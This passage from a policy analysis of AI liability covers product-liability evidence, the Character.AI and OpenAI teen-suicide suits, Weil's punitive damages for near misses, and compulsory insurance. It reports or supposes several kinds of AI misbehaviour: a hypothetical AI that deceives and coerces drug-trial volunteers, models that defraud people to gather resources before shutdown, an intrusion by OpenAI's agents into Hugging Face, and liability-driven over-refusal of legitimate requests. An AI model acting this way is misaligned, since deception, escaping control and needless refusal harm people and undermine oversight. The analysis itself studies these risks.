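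"The Uneasy Case for Product Liability" is weakest for the harms at issue here, because it concerns harm to a company's own customers. Polinsky and Shavell accept that liability is easier to justify when a company injures strangers, since its customers have less reason to leave. For example, Exxon's revenue rose from $22.2 billion to $23.6 billion in the quarter after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. The bystander in the pathogen case and the patient in the hospital case are both strangers to the developer. An AI developer blamed for an epidemic would surely lose more customers than Exxon did, but it might lose very few over smaller attacks on strangers. This makes liability more necessary for dangerous capabilities than for ordinary product defects, though it does not show that liability would work.

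### Effects on new products

Companies can also respond by changing what they develop. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared large American manufacturers with different liability costs. At average costs, liability raised research and development spending relative to firm size by 15%, but at very high costs it reduced innovation.

Higher liability costs could plausibly lead a company to spend more on research, because it can reduce its liability by designing safer products. But Viscusi and Moore compared firms in a single period, so it is hard to tell cause from effect. Firms that develop novel products may face higher liability costs because those products are riskier. Research spending is also a poor measure of safety.

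A crisis in medical implants gives clearer evidence that companies respond to lawsuits. Vitek, the leading manufacturer of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its implants failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer and could afford to pay. Similar suits followed against suppliers of silicone for breast implants. These suppliers earned little from implants and faced a large liability risk, so many stopped selling materials to makers of any kind of implant.

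In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2019) used patents from 1985 to 1995 to measure how the lawsuits affected innovation. They compared implants with other medical devices, leaving out the jaw and breast implants that had prompted the suits. Implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices. It also fell relative to patenting by foreign companies, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. The suppliers' own patenting did not fall. Congress exempted most material suppliers from liability in 1998, and implant patenting recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, without deducting the cost of injuries that some of those devices might have caused.

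The suppliers responded to liability by leaving the market. Galasso and Luo expect similar withdrawals where harm is hard to predict and the supplier's customers are small firms that might go bankrupt, and they give AI as a natural example. A frontier developer might, for instance, stop selling access to medical start-ups while continuing to serve large hospitals. That would reduce danger if the start-ups were careless. Otherwise, it would only deprive patients of useful products.

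A second study, Galasso and Luo's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024), followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a large group of suits was pending, about seven years on average, the defendant was about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new device in the same category. Applications recovered around the second year after the litigation ended. Applications in other categories did not fall, and neither did the companies' overall patenting.

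Devices introduced during and after the litigation also seemed safer, with fewer reports of death and injury. This is close to what the economic theory predicts. But Galasso and Luo did not know how many patients had used each device, so fewer reports might partly reflect less use, or doctors' reluctance to try a suspect device on their sickest patients.

### What AI companies did after families sued

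Character.AI and OpenAI both changed their chatbots within weeks of lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers. The table lists their main changes alongside other events from the same period.

| Date | What the company did | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI announces tighter content limits for minors and a notice with a suicide-prevention number | Megan Garcia sues |
| December 2024 | Character.AI announces a separate model for users under 18 | Two Texas families sue, and the state's attorney general opens an investigation |
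| March 2025 | Character.AI offers parents weekly summaries of activity | Garcia's suit is pending |
| 4 August 2025 | OpenAI introduces reminders to take breaks and promises to detect distress better | The Raines have not yet sued |
| 26 August 2025 | OpenAI publishes plans for stronger safeguards | The Raines sue |
| 2 September 2025 | OpenAI promises parental controls within a month | The suit is in the news |
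| 29 September 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has begun an inquiry into chatbots, and Adam Raine's father has testified in the Senate |
| 29 October 2025 | Character.AI announces a ban on open-ended chats for users under 18 | More families have sued, and California has passed a law on companion chatbots |
| January 2026 | OpenAI starts estimating users' ages; Character.AI and Google agree to settle | California's law takes effect |

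The changes were substantial. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, reports that Character.AI introduced age checks along with the ban and claimed to go further than its competitors. When the parties settled, Character.AI and the families' law firm issued a joint statement praising the company's "innovative and decisive steps" on teenagers' safety, according to Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*. Both sides had an interest in that description, since it could improve the company's reputation and let the law firm claim to have achieved something.

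Companies responded quickly to the first suits, before any court had ruled on them, which suggests that the lawsuits mattered. But the dates cannot show how much. By the time Character.AI banned open-ended chats for minors, it also faced an FTC inquiry, a new state law and months of bad press, and two senators had just proposed banning AI companions for minors. OpenAI had promised some of its changes three weeks before the Raines sued. Companies may also have planned some features long before announcing them.

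Comparing companies with and without such suits would help only a little. Meta announced parental controls for its AI characters in October 2025, although neither Garcia nor the Raines had sued it. Fear of being sued next could explain that, but so could the FTC inquiry or bad publicity. If Goldberg and Zipursky are right about how suits, press and regulators reinforce one another, the separate effect of lawsuits may not be well defined. Internal messages about why managers approved each change would be better evidence than the dates of the changes.

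These cases are also better evidence about ordinary product safety than about dangerous capabilities. The victims were users, their deaths attracted intense publicity, and parental controls are fairly cheap. Delaying its best model because of a small chance of an epidemic would cost a developer much more, and there would be no identifiable victim to draw its attention to the risk.

### Ways to reduce liability without reducing danger

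Internal documents help claimants prove what a company knew, so a company can protect itself by testing less or writing less down. Incident reports for medical devices illustrate the incentive to do so. Between 1999 and 2019, the Food and Drug Administration collected 5.8 million of these reports in a database that the public could not see. Galasso and Luo found that reports in the public database were associated with a higher risk of litigation, while additional hidden reports were not. Lawyers search the public reports for possible cases. But industry insiders told Galasso and Luo that companies did not commonly use the hidden database to conceal serious incidents, and the data did not suggest it either.

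In October 2025, a judge in Washington, D.C. found that Meta's lawyers had advised its social media researchers to block or alter findings about harm to teenagers in order to limit the company's liability. Meta denied that anyone had deleted findings.

It remains a prediction that the threat of lawsuits will discourage AI developers from testing for dangers. Ramakrishnan makes the same prediction about safety research. Outsiders would struggle to confirm it, because a test that nobody ran leaves no results. OpenAI published its "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra while many suits against the company were pending, so litigation has not entirely stopped it from disclosing dangers. A company is probably most tempted to avoid testing when it suspects a danger that would be expensive to fix. It has less to fear from testing if it would fix whatever it found.

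A company might also delay a repair for fear that claimants would present it as an admission that the original was defective. The device companies seemed to wait for litigation to end before introducing new products, and people in the industry told Galasso and Luo that this fear was one reason. The chatbot companies behaved differently. OpenAI promised parental controls a week after the Raines sued, even though it maintains that ChatGPT had already directed Adam more than 100 times to crisis lines and people he trusted, as Calvert reports. Updating software is much quicker than redesigning an implant, and the publicity may have made waiting worse for the company than acting.

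Companies can also use contracts to limit their liability. OpenAI's consumer terms cap what it owes a user, in most cases at $100 or the last 12 months' fees, whichever is greater. xAI relied on its terms in its suit against Ashley St. Clair. Such clauses were common in software long before these suits, so they are not a response to them. They also cannot stop people who never agreed to them from suing. A developer could instead require a business customer to reimburse it for damages, which may improve safety if that customer controls what an agent can do. But this gives the developer little protection if the customer cannot pay.

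A large company can also limit its liability by moving risky work into a subsidiary with few assets. Evidence from pollution suggests that this protection makes companies less careful. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court made it harder to hold parent companies responsible for their subsidiaries' pollution. Pat Akey and Ian Appel found that subsidiaries' toxic emissions then rose by 5% to 9%.

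The use of thinly funded affiliates to shield frontier AI development from liability is still a prediction. The closest case is Google's relationship with Character Technologies. Nolan reports that Google paid $2.7 billion in August 2024 to license the start-up's technology and rehire its founders, while the start-up kept running the app. The families' lawyers say the founders had left Google because it refused to release a chatbot they had developed. But Google never owned the start-up, and nothing public shows that it arranged the deal to avoid liability. Google also settled alongside Character Technologies.

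Finally, developers can respond by making their models refuse useful requests. A developer may have to pay for harm caused by an answer, but a biologist whose vaccine work stalls because the model refused to help will hardly ever have a claim. Liability therefore favours refusal even where answering would do more good than harm. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* makes a similar point about new products, which may be safer overall but do badly in court because their risks are unfamiliar.

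Character.AI's ban is some evidence of this response, since it ended harmless conversations along with dangerous ones. According to Nolan, lawyers for the families worried about suddenly cutting off teenagers who had become emotionally dependent on the characters. In biology and cybersecurity, it is harder to tell whether liability causes excessive refusals, because a developer may also refuse for ethical reasons or because of its own safety policy. Competition pushes the other way, since frustrated customers can switch to a more permissive model.

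### Pressure on rivals

A developer that takes every worthwhile precaution with its own model can still make the world more dangerous by causing its rivals to hurry. Weil, who wants liability to be central to AI governance, concedes in *The limits of liability* (2024) that liability cannot realistically cover this effect. In his example, a leading developer publishes details that help slower companies catch up, and the other leaders respond by moving faster and less cautiously. If one of them then causes an accident, its own decision to cut corners comes between the first developer's publication and the harm. Weil thinks holding the first developer liable would be neither feasible nor appropriate.

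Making the rival pay for its own accidents would help, but might not be enough. In the first worked example, a $4 million safeguard reduced expected harm by $10 million. Suppose a rival can release its model a month earlier by skipping the safeguard, and earns $20 million from the extra month. Only $2 million of that comes from customers benefiting sooner, and the other $18 million is business taken from another developer.

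| | Rival | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Saving on the safeguard | $4m | $4m |
| Gain from releasing earlier | $20m | $2m |
| Additional expected harm | −$10m | −$10m |
| Net result | $14m | −$4m |

The rival expects to pay for all the harm but still leaves the safeguard out, because it counts the business it takes from others as a gain. Under negligence, it could owe damages for the missing safeguard, but in this example they would not change its decision either. Liability makes companies pay for harm to outsiders, but the race still gives them a private reward for being first.

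A developer that discovers a better safeguard can use it to reduce its own liability, but has little financial reason to share it with competitors. Weil suggests prizes and public subsidies for safety research.

### Disasters without earlier incidents

Weil acknowledges that his proposal to charge developers extra after smaller accidents cannot work for a type of disaster that is unlikely to be preceded by smaller accidents.

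Courts should have more chances to hear cases before a disaster with cyberattacks than with biological attacks. Attackers may use a model to break into many companies' networks before they use it to disable a hospital. Someone who tries and fails to make a pathogen with a model's help may injure nobody and go unnoticed, and the first attempt that does harm could cause an epidemic.

### Developers out of reach

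Liability in one country may also have little influence on developers elsewhere. Weil warns that strict rules could push AI development into countries with weaker ones. A company that moved its researchers abroad but kept property in the United States could still have to pay for injuries there, but collecting damages from a foreign developer with no American property would be harder.

Such a foreign developer can also add to the pressure on companies that American courts can reach, because it may take customers from any that delay a release for safety, and it does not face the same liability. Weil proposes treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments against AI developers, but a treaty would help only if the foreign developer's own government joined.

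## Punitive damages for near misses

A developer has no financial reason to guard against the part of a loss that exceeds its assets, because no court could collect it. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes collecting the money earlier. A flaw that could lead to a million deaths may be much more likely to injure a few dozen people first. If that smaller accident reached court, the developer would pay for the victims' injuries and also pay punitive damages for the catastrophe it had risked. Weil was still defending the proposal in February 2026, when Harvard College (2026) advertised a talk in which he would combine it with strict liability and compulsory insurance.

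### Which accidents would count

Weil calls a risk "uninsurable" if victims could not collect damages after the harm occurred. Human extinction is the extreme case, but a loss that bankrupts the developer and exhausts its insurance also qualifies. He told AXRP that existing policies stop at around $10 billion, while his paper sets the threshold at $1 trillion. In practice he would start with a low threshold and let developers raise it by showing that they can buy more coverage. A developer with a $100 billion policy would owe ordinary damages for harms up to that amount, and only the risk of larger harms would count toward punitive damages.

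A near miss is a smaller accident that, as Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* puts it, could easily have gone much worse. Weil's usual example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people instead of reporting the problem, and some of them fall ill. A court can compensate them, but the developer presumably believed the system was honest when releasing it, and could not have ruled out that a dishonest system would do something worse.

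This reasoning implies three conditions for punitive damages. Someone must have suffered a harm that a court can compensate. The developer must have created an uninsurable risk that a reasonable company would have recognised at the time. Most importantly, the precautions that would have prevented the small harm must also reduce the large risk, because a developer facing punitive damages will try to prevent the accidents that trigger them. Better tests for deception would probably make both the drug injuries and a far worse betrayal less likely. Correcting an error in the system's dosage calculations would help the patients but do little to prevent a catastrophe.

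### The formula

Weil gives the calculation in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. The punitive award to one claimant, S, is

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA).

N is the expected uninsurable harm from the developer's conduct, which is the sum of each disaster's probability multiplied by its size. CP is the claimant's compensatory damages, and CT is the total compensable harm the conduct could be expected to cause. EP is an elasticity that measures how closely the uninsurable risk follows the risk of the claimant's injury. For precautions that halve the expected injury, EP is 1 if they also halve the uninsurable risk, and 0.2 if they reduce it by only 10%. EA is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms.

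Suppose a system has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a $5 trillion loss and a 1-in-100 chance of causing a $10 million accident. N is then $50 million and CT is $100,000. Assume for now that this is the only kind of accident, so EP equals EA. If the accident happens, the victims receive $10 million in compensation, so CP/CT is 100. The punitive award is $50 million × 100, or $5 billion, which is 500 times the compensation. The developer has a 1-in-100 chance of paying it, so its expected punitive payment is $50 million, the same as the expected cost of the catastrophe.

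Weil also suggests estimating CT from the harm the system has actually done. In this example, CT would then be $10 million, and the punitive award would fall to $50 million. The developer would expect to pay only $500,000 for a $50 million risk. Using expected harm better fits his stated aim that developers should expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause. The difference matters less for a system that causes many small accidents, because the actual total will probably be close to the expected one.

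The formula uses the elasticities to assign larger punitive damages to the most revealing accidents. Suppose the system could cause two kinds of $10 million accident, each with a 1-in-200 chance. One involves deception and has an elasticity of 0.8, and the other is a simple error with an elasticity of 0.2. The average elasticity is 0.5, so the formula gives punitive damages of $8 billion for the deception and $2 billion for the error. The expected total of these damages is still $50 million.

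Because the formula divides by the average, it charges all of N even when every accident is only weakly related to the catastrophe. If both elasticities were 0.01, each accident would still lead to $5 billion in punitive damages. A court would therefore have to check that the same precautions reduce both risks before using the formula.

### What the Constitution allows

In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Supreme Court held that a punitive award 500 times the compensation was so excessive that it violated due process. BMW had sold an Alabama doctor a repainted car as new, and the state courts had awarded him $4,000 for the car's lost value and $2 million in punitive damages. The Court told judges to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compared with the actual or potential harm, and what penalties the law set for similar conduct.

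The Court tightened the limit in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), where an insurer had refused to settle a claim against a customer and exposed him to a judgment above his policy limit. The jury's award included $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. The Court struck down the punitive award and said that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive damages to compensation would be constitutional. It would allow higher ratios for especially bad conduct that caused little financial loss. But when the compensation is substantial, an equal punitive award may be the most that due process permits.

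In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), the Court upheld a punitive award 526 times the compensation, partly because the defendant's fraudulent scheme could have cost the victim millions. *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), a suit by a smoker's widow, largely prevents Weil from using this reasoning about potential harm to support punitive damages for near misses. The Court held that jurors may not punish a company for injuring people outside the suit, though they may consider those people when judging how reprehensible the conduct was. It also explained that the potential harm in its earlier cases was harm to the claimant. If a $5 trillion loss fell evenly on about 340 million Americans, one claimant's share would be roughly $15,000, which is negligible beside a $10 million injury.

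Many state legislatures have capped punitive damages. Florida normally limits them to three times the compensation and Colorado to an amount equal to the compensation, while Virginia allows no more than $350,000 in any case. Nebraska does not permit them. California and New York have no general cap.

| Limit | Largest punitive award on $10m | Share of the $5bn that deterrence requires |
|---|---|---|
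| Nine times compensation | $90m | 1.8% |
| Florida's usual cap | $30m | 0.6% |
| Equal to compensation | $10m | 0.2% |
| Virginia's cap | $350,000 | 0.007% |

These limits would reduce how much the developer is willing to spend on safety. A safeguard that halved the chances of both the accident and the catastrophe would save the developer about $25 million under Weil's formula, but only $500,000 with a nine-to-one limit. The developer would therefore decline any such safeguard that cost more than $500,000.

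### Recklessness, and who could change the law

Most states also require malice or recklessness. California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and if the defendant is a corporation, a senior manager must generally have been involved. A developer that ignored its own staff's warnings might owe punitive damages. One that took every known precaution before releasing a model with a 1-in-100,000 chance of disaster probably would not, although the expected harm is just as large.

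Weil would drop this requirement for his purposes. Economists such as Polinsky and Shavell justify punitive damages as a correction for harm that escapes ordinary liability. If only one victim in four sues, for example, quadrupling the damages restores the incentive to take care. This calculation doesn't depend on the developer's state of mind. Judges more often treat punitive damages as a way to express society's disapproval. Weil admitted on the AXRP podcast that judges had not followed Polinsky and Shavell and would probably not follow him either.

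State courts mostly created the recklessness requirement and could drop it, but a legislature is more likely to do so. Removing a statutory cap would normally take a new statute. No legislature can overrule the Supreme Court on due process, but Weil suggests that a statute passed in advance would at least give companies fair notice of what they might owe, which was one of the Court's concerns in *Gore*.

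Fair notice would not resolve the Court's other concern in *Williams*, that it is unfair to punish a company for injuries to strangers whose claims it had no chance to contest. Weil's supporters could reply that his award charges the developer for a risk it took itself, and that the developer's experts can contest the size of that risk at trial. The distinction is reasonable, but the Court would have to accept it and also relax the ratio in *Campbell*.

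A legislature might do better to make the charge a civil penalty owed to the state. *Campbell* and *Williams* concern punitive damages in private suits, whereas courts would review a civil penalty under the Constitution's ban on excessive fines, comparing its size with the gravity of the offence. But the legislature would have to define an offence serious enough to justify billions of dollars, and ordinary careful development might not qualify.

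A penalty would also avoid giving a claimant 500 times what they lost. Weil proposes a partial version, a statute that would divert some of each punitive award into an AI safety fund. Indiana already sends 75% of punitive awards to a fund for victims of violent crime. But if too much of the award goes to a fund, victims and their lawyers have less reason to pursue the punitive claim.

### Can a jury estimate the risk?

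The award depends on the probability of an event that has never happened. Weil would start estimating it from model evaluations. For each route to disaster, evaluators would use one set of tests to estimate the chance that the system is capable of following it, and another to estimate the chance that it would do so if it could. If those chances were 1% and 0.1%, their product would be the 1 in 100,000 used above. Multiplying each route's probability by the size of its loss and adding the results gives a minimum for N, because evaluators will have missed some routes.

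Expert witnesses could easily disagree by a factor of 100. If one puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in a million, the punitive award is $500 million; if another puts it at 1 in 10,000, the award is $50 billion. These errors do not cancel out, so Weil's point that juries need only be right on average does not help. If half of all juries chose each figure, the average award would be about $25 billion, five times the correct one.

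Hindsight is another source of error. Weil insists that N reflect what the developer knew, or should have known, when it trained or released the system. The accident may help show what the developer should have known, but jurors should not treat it as proof that a catastrophe was likely. Hindsight can also lower the award. Jurors who decide that the accident had a 1-in-10 chance of happening, rather than 1-in-100, would raise CT to $1 million and cut the punitive award to $500 million.

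Separate trials could multiply the punitive damages, because American law doesn't require their juries to agree on a figure. Suppose the accident injures people in ten states, and the jury in each state counts only the expected harm in that state as CT. Each jury would award $5 billion, so the developer would pay for the same risk ten times.

A fixed formula would give jurors less discretion. The economist Robin Hanson proposed one based on a checklist of warning signs, in which the award rises with each sign the incident shows. Weil told AXRP that Hanson's formula seems arbitrary and weights all the signs equally, even though some matter more than others and some are matters of degree. He would accept a formula in a statute if someone found a good one.

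Weil also argues that regulators face a harder problem, because they must know both how large the risk is and what to do about it. That is true when they write a complete set of safety rules. But a regulator can require a cheap and plainly useful precaution without estimating the size of the catastrophic risk, which Weil's juries would always have to do.

### Rare awards

Even a perfectly accurate award is a noisy signal. In the example, 99 of every 100 such releases never lead to the accident, and their developers pay nothing. A manager may reasonably expect to leave before the company has to pay, and a $5 billion award does not show the company which of its many decisions was at fault. Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, suggested to Weil that ten near misses would guide companies much better than one. Weil agreed that more would help, but replied that in principle the expectation of such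 awards is enough, and that if developers feared them sufficiently, courts might never have to make one.

Insurance usually lets a company replace a rare, large loss with regular premiums, and an insurer would charge more for a riskier model. Weil wants insurers to restrain developers that underestimate the danger. But California and New York generally do not let companies insure against punitive damages, on the theory that insurance would defeat the punishment. States with such a ban would have to lift it before insurers could play this role in the punitive part of his proposal.

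The award also works only if the developer has $5 billion. A start-up with $10 million could compensate the victims of the accident but would then have nothing left for punitive damages. Charging for the catastrophe in advance means that a court has to collect $5 billion instead of $5 trillion, which helps with the largest developers but not the smallest.

### Preventing the accident but not the catastrophe

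A developer might also train its model to avoid the small accidents that bring lawsuits, while doing nothing about the larger danger. Weil's formula guards against this. If the developer halves the chance of the accident to 1 in 200 without making the catastrophe any less likely, CT falls to $50,000 and the punitive award doubles to $10 billion. The developer still expects to pay $50 million in punitive damages and saves only $50,000 in expected compensation.

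Weil notes, as an exception, that a developer pays no punitive damages if it eliminates compensable accidents altogether. The defence weakens before that point, because the award grows as accidents become rarer and eventually exceeds what the developer owns. The table shows this for a developer with $100 billion.

| Chance of the $10m accident | Punitive award under the formula | Expected payment if the developer could always pay | Expected payment with $100bn in assets |
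|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $5bn | $50m | $50m |
| 1 in 1,000 | $50bn | $50m | $50m |
| 1 in 10,000 | $500bn | $50m | $10m |
| 1 in 100,000 | $5tn | $50m | $1m |

Once the accident is rarer than 1 in 2,000, this developer saves money by making it even rarer, although the catastrophe remains just as likely. It could also save money by hiding accidents or making it harder for victims to discover that its model was involved. But the prospect of a huge award would encourage lawyers to look for such cases, so concealment could increase or decrease.

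The last row describes a disaster that comes without warning. The accident is as rare as the catastrophe, so the punitive award equals the entire $5 trillion loss, which nobody could pay. A biological attack could happen this way. Weil expects better warning when models act on their own. A model might defraud people to gather resources for a larger plan before anyone shut it down, or pursue a goal so narrow that it would not try to avoid getting caught. He told AXRP that his scheme depends on a high probability of at least one near miss before the catastrophe.

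### Research that only prevents the catastrophe

Chen and Hua's *Product Safety in the Age of AI* presents a related economic model. It covers products such as self-driving cars, where either the human user or the AI can make a mistake that injures a third party. The AI also creates a risk of an extreme event. The manufacturer decides how much control to give the AI and how much to spend on safety research. Because the cost of an extreme event is too large for the manufacturer to be made to pay in full, it may give the AI too much control.

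Making the manufacturer pay damages greater than the actual harm in ordinary accidents can correct this. Chen and Hua find that the extra liability can make society better off even when it leads the manufacturer to spend less on research. If research makes the AI safer in general, a well-designed liability rule can produce both the right amount of autonomy and the right amount of research. Presenting the work, Hua (2024) added that the best rule would set different damages for AI errors and human errors even when the losses are identical.

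However, if the manufacturer can direct research specifically at the extreme risk, liability cannot produce a fully efficient outcome. In the version published in *The Economic Journal*, Chen and Hua conclude that regulation limiting the extreme risk can do better in that case.

In the earlier example, suppose a $10 million research programme would halve the chance of the $5 trillion catastrophe but leave the chance of the $10 million accident at 1 in 100. The programme would reduce society's expected losses by $25 million. If the law always set punitive damages at 500 times compensation, the developer would expect to pay $50 million in punitive damages with or without the programme. Under Weil's formula, the jury would halve N, the award would fall to $2.5 billion, and the developer would expect to save $25 million in punitive damages by running the programme.

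His formula therefore rewards research that a fixed multiple does not, but only if jurors can tell a 1-in-100,000 risk from a 1-in-200,000 risk, which seems very unlikely with today's evaluations. A fixed formula has a drawback too, because the simpler it is, the more likely it is to leave out precautions that affect only the catastrophe.

### The 2026 intrusions as near misses

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents resembles the near misses Weil describes, and it probably meets his main condition. Stronger isolation and closer monitoring would have made the attack less likely, and would also make it less likely that an escaped model disables a hospital or a power grid. These precautions would do almost nothing about a user who asks for help with a pathogen, so a court should not count biological risks when it sets OpenAI's punitive damages for this attack.

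It is harder to establish how much larger the harm could have been. OpenAI could argue that its agents had a narrow goal and would have stopped once they achieved it. Weil accepts that a developer may have risked little if it can show it had good reason beforehand to be confident that its agents would stop, but he doubts that most developers could show this. OpenAI published its "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra in September, after the July attack, so the rating would be stronger evidence in a case about a later incident.

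Under current law, a claimant would also need evidence of recklessness. LASST's allegations about what OpenAI knew and which safeguards it had switched off could, if proved, show it. Penningtons' *AI liability enters the real world* predicts that English judges will reject the excuse that "the AI did it" and apply the usual tests of duty, foreseeability, causation and reasonable care. But even proof of recklessness might not be enough for punitive damages in an English court. Since *Rookes v. Barnard* (1964), English courts have awarded them mainly for abuses by public officials and for wrongs that the defendant calculated would be profitable.

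The clearest obstacle to punitive damages for the intrusions is the lack of a compensatory award to add them to. No victim is publicly known to have sued, and LASST cannot recover damages. Weil's rule might have given Hugging Face a strong reason to sue by making a claim worth far more than the cost of repairing the affected systems.

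## Compulsory insurance, liability caps and state compensation

Compulsory insurance would make a developer pay for the risk of a catastrophe before any accident, whereas Weil's punitive damages would apply after a smaller accident had happened. The developer could not release a model until an insurer had agreed to pay for the harm the model might cause. It would pay the premium even if nothing went wrong, so a later bankruptcy would not spare it the cost. If insurers charged less for safer models, the developer could save money by adding safeguards. Because insurers would have to pay the claims, they would also have a reason to inspect developers' work and refuse to cover reckless ones.

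### How a premium replaces damages

Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $20 billion loss, and a safeguard would halve that chance. An insurer whose premium covered only expected claims would charge $20 million without the safeguard and $10 million with it. The table shows how much two developers would save by adding the safeguard.

| Developer's assets | Saving without insurance | Saving if the premium reflects the safeguard | Saving if the premium ignores it |
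|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $5,000 | $10 million | $0 |
| $100 billion | $10 million | $10 million | $0 |

Insurance makes the safeguard worth 2,000 times as much to the start-up, although the start-up would need richer investors to afford the premium. The large developer could already pay for the whole loss, so insurance adds nothing to its incentive. If the insurer cannot tell a safe model from a dangerous one, insurance removes the incentive that damages created, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers limit it with deductibles, inspections and conditions, such as refusing cyber cover to companies that do not use multi-factor authentication.

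For AI agents, the conditions of an insurance policy may matter more than its price. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) argues that accurate premiums alone only move losses from one party to another. The risk of very large losses falls when the insurer's information about an agent also triggers a control before the damage happens.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) cites two studies of pollution that support the basic mechanism. Judson Boomhower found that small oil and gas producers in Texas caused less environmental damage after the state began requiring producers to show that they could pay for it. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White found that leaks from underground fuel tanks in Michigan fell by more than 20% after private insurance replaced a state fund that paid for cleanup. But fuel tanks leak often enough for insurers to learn which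 ones are dangerous.

### Which risks insurers can carry

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) applies six criteria for an insurable risk, condensed from a list Baruch Berliner published in 1982. The three hardest to meet for a catastrophe are that insurers can estimate the risk, that losses do not all occur at once, and that the industry has enough capital to pay.

Insurers have some basis for estimating cyber risk because they have sold cyber policies for decades. Trout reports that claims on those policies came to only 32% of premiums in 2017, the year of the destructive NotPetya attack. That figure slightly understates insurers' losses from cyberattacks, because the drug company Merck claimed its $1.4 billion NotPetya loss on property policies. AI agents are newer, and insurers have no record of settled claims for them.

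Biological risk is harder to estimate. Life insurers model natural pandemics and came through COVID-19 fairly well, while business-interruption insurers lost heavily because they had not foreseen long lockdowns. A developer's insurer would instead need to know how much one model raises the chance of a deliberate epidemic. The trial with 153 novices was too small to settle this.

How much capital an insurer needs depends on whether its claims are independent. Suppose it sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $10 million claim. It expects to pay $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, $200 million will be enough in about 998 years out of 1,000. If all the customers use the same AI model and a single flaw would trigger all their claims at once, the insurer's average annual payout is still $100 million, but it has a 1% chance each year of owing $10 billion. Kevin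 Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, as aicentral reports in *The coverage gap*. He said they could not handle a failure in a widely used model that set off thousands of claims at once.

An epidemic is an even more extreme case, because it would strike every country and many kinds of insurance together.

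The last limit on insurance is how much capital insurers have. Trout estimates that no company can buy much more than $20 billion of commercial cover, and that all American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion to absorb losses. A million deaths at $1.25 million each would cost $1.25 trillion. The $20 billion would cover several outages the size of CrowdStrike's, so private insurance could plausibly handle a serious cyberattack, but not a severe epidemic.

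### Nuclear power

Congress faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when utilities would not build nuclear plants without insurance and insurers would not sell enough of it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to buy as much insurance as they could get and limited their liability beyond that.

The current scheme has two layers. Operators buy $500 million of cover for each site from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies. If an accident costs more, the owners of every large reactor in the country contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a 5% surcharge if needed. With about 95 reactors, the two layers total roughly $16 billion. In practice they cover whoever caused the accident, including suppliers. In a serious accident, the operator gives up most of its legal defences.

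*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) recommends a comparable structure for AI and describes the government as the third layer of the nuclear scheme. But above the cap, the statute only requires Congress to review the accident and take whatever action it considers necessary to compensate the public, and no fund exists for that purpose.

An operator with one reactor would pay at most about $166 million toward compensating the victims of an accident it caused, however many there were. In *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), people living near planned reactors argued that the cap was unconstitutional, and a trial judge agreed, partly because he thought it encouraged irresponsibility. The Supreme Court reversed his ruling, reasoning that the licensing process was just as rigorous with the cap as without it, and that the utility would suffer perhaps the largest losses.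 The accident at Three Mile Island the following year fit this reasoning. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, while cleaning up the reactor cost around $1 billion. An AI developer might not suffer a comparable loss, because a model that helped start an epidemic would still work.

Sharing the second layer gives operators a reason to watch one another. After Three Mile Island, operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) describes a case in which a utility ignored the institute's warnings. The institute took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and two top executives lost their jobs. Trout also credits the insurers, who inspect reactors and charge more for the worse ones.

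Trout's 2025 paper uses nuclear power to test how well insurers judge risk. Premiums in a 1981 study implied one serious accident in every 400 years of reactor operation, while a government-commissioned report had estimated one in every 20,000 years. Later experience was closer to the insurers' figure. However, the study appeared two years after the Three Mile Island accident, so the premiums may simply have reflected that accident.

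In 2023 Japan's government estimated the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at ¥23.4 trillion, or about $160 billion, ten times the American cap. Compensation accounted for ¥9.2 trillion of that. Japanese law set no cap on the operator's liability, but it required only ¥120 billion of insurance or other security per site. The operator, Tepco, could not pay the rest, so the state lent it the money and took control of the company.

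### Vaccines and emergency countermeasures

Lawsuits over the diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus vaccine drove manufacturers out of the market in the 1980s. Congress responded in 1986 with a compensation programme that lets an injured person claim against the federal government without proving that anyone was careless. For injuries on an official list, the vaccine is presumed to be the cause. The programme pays for medical care and lost earnings, up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, and $250,000 for a death. By 2025 it had paid more than $5 billion.

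The programme is funded by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. A manufacturer with an excellent safety record pays the same rate as one with a poor record, so the tax does not encourage care. Claimants who are unhappy with the result can still sue the manufacturer in some circumstances, but the Supreme Court held in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that they cannot sue over a defective design. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, arguing that the ruling left nobody to ensure that manufacturers kept their designs up to date.

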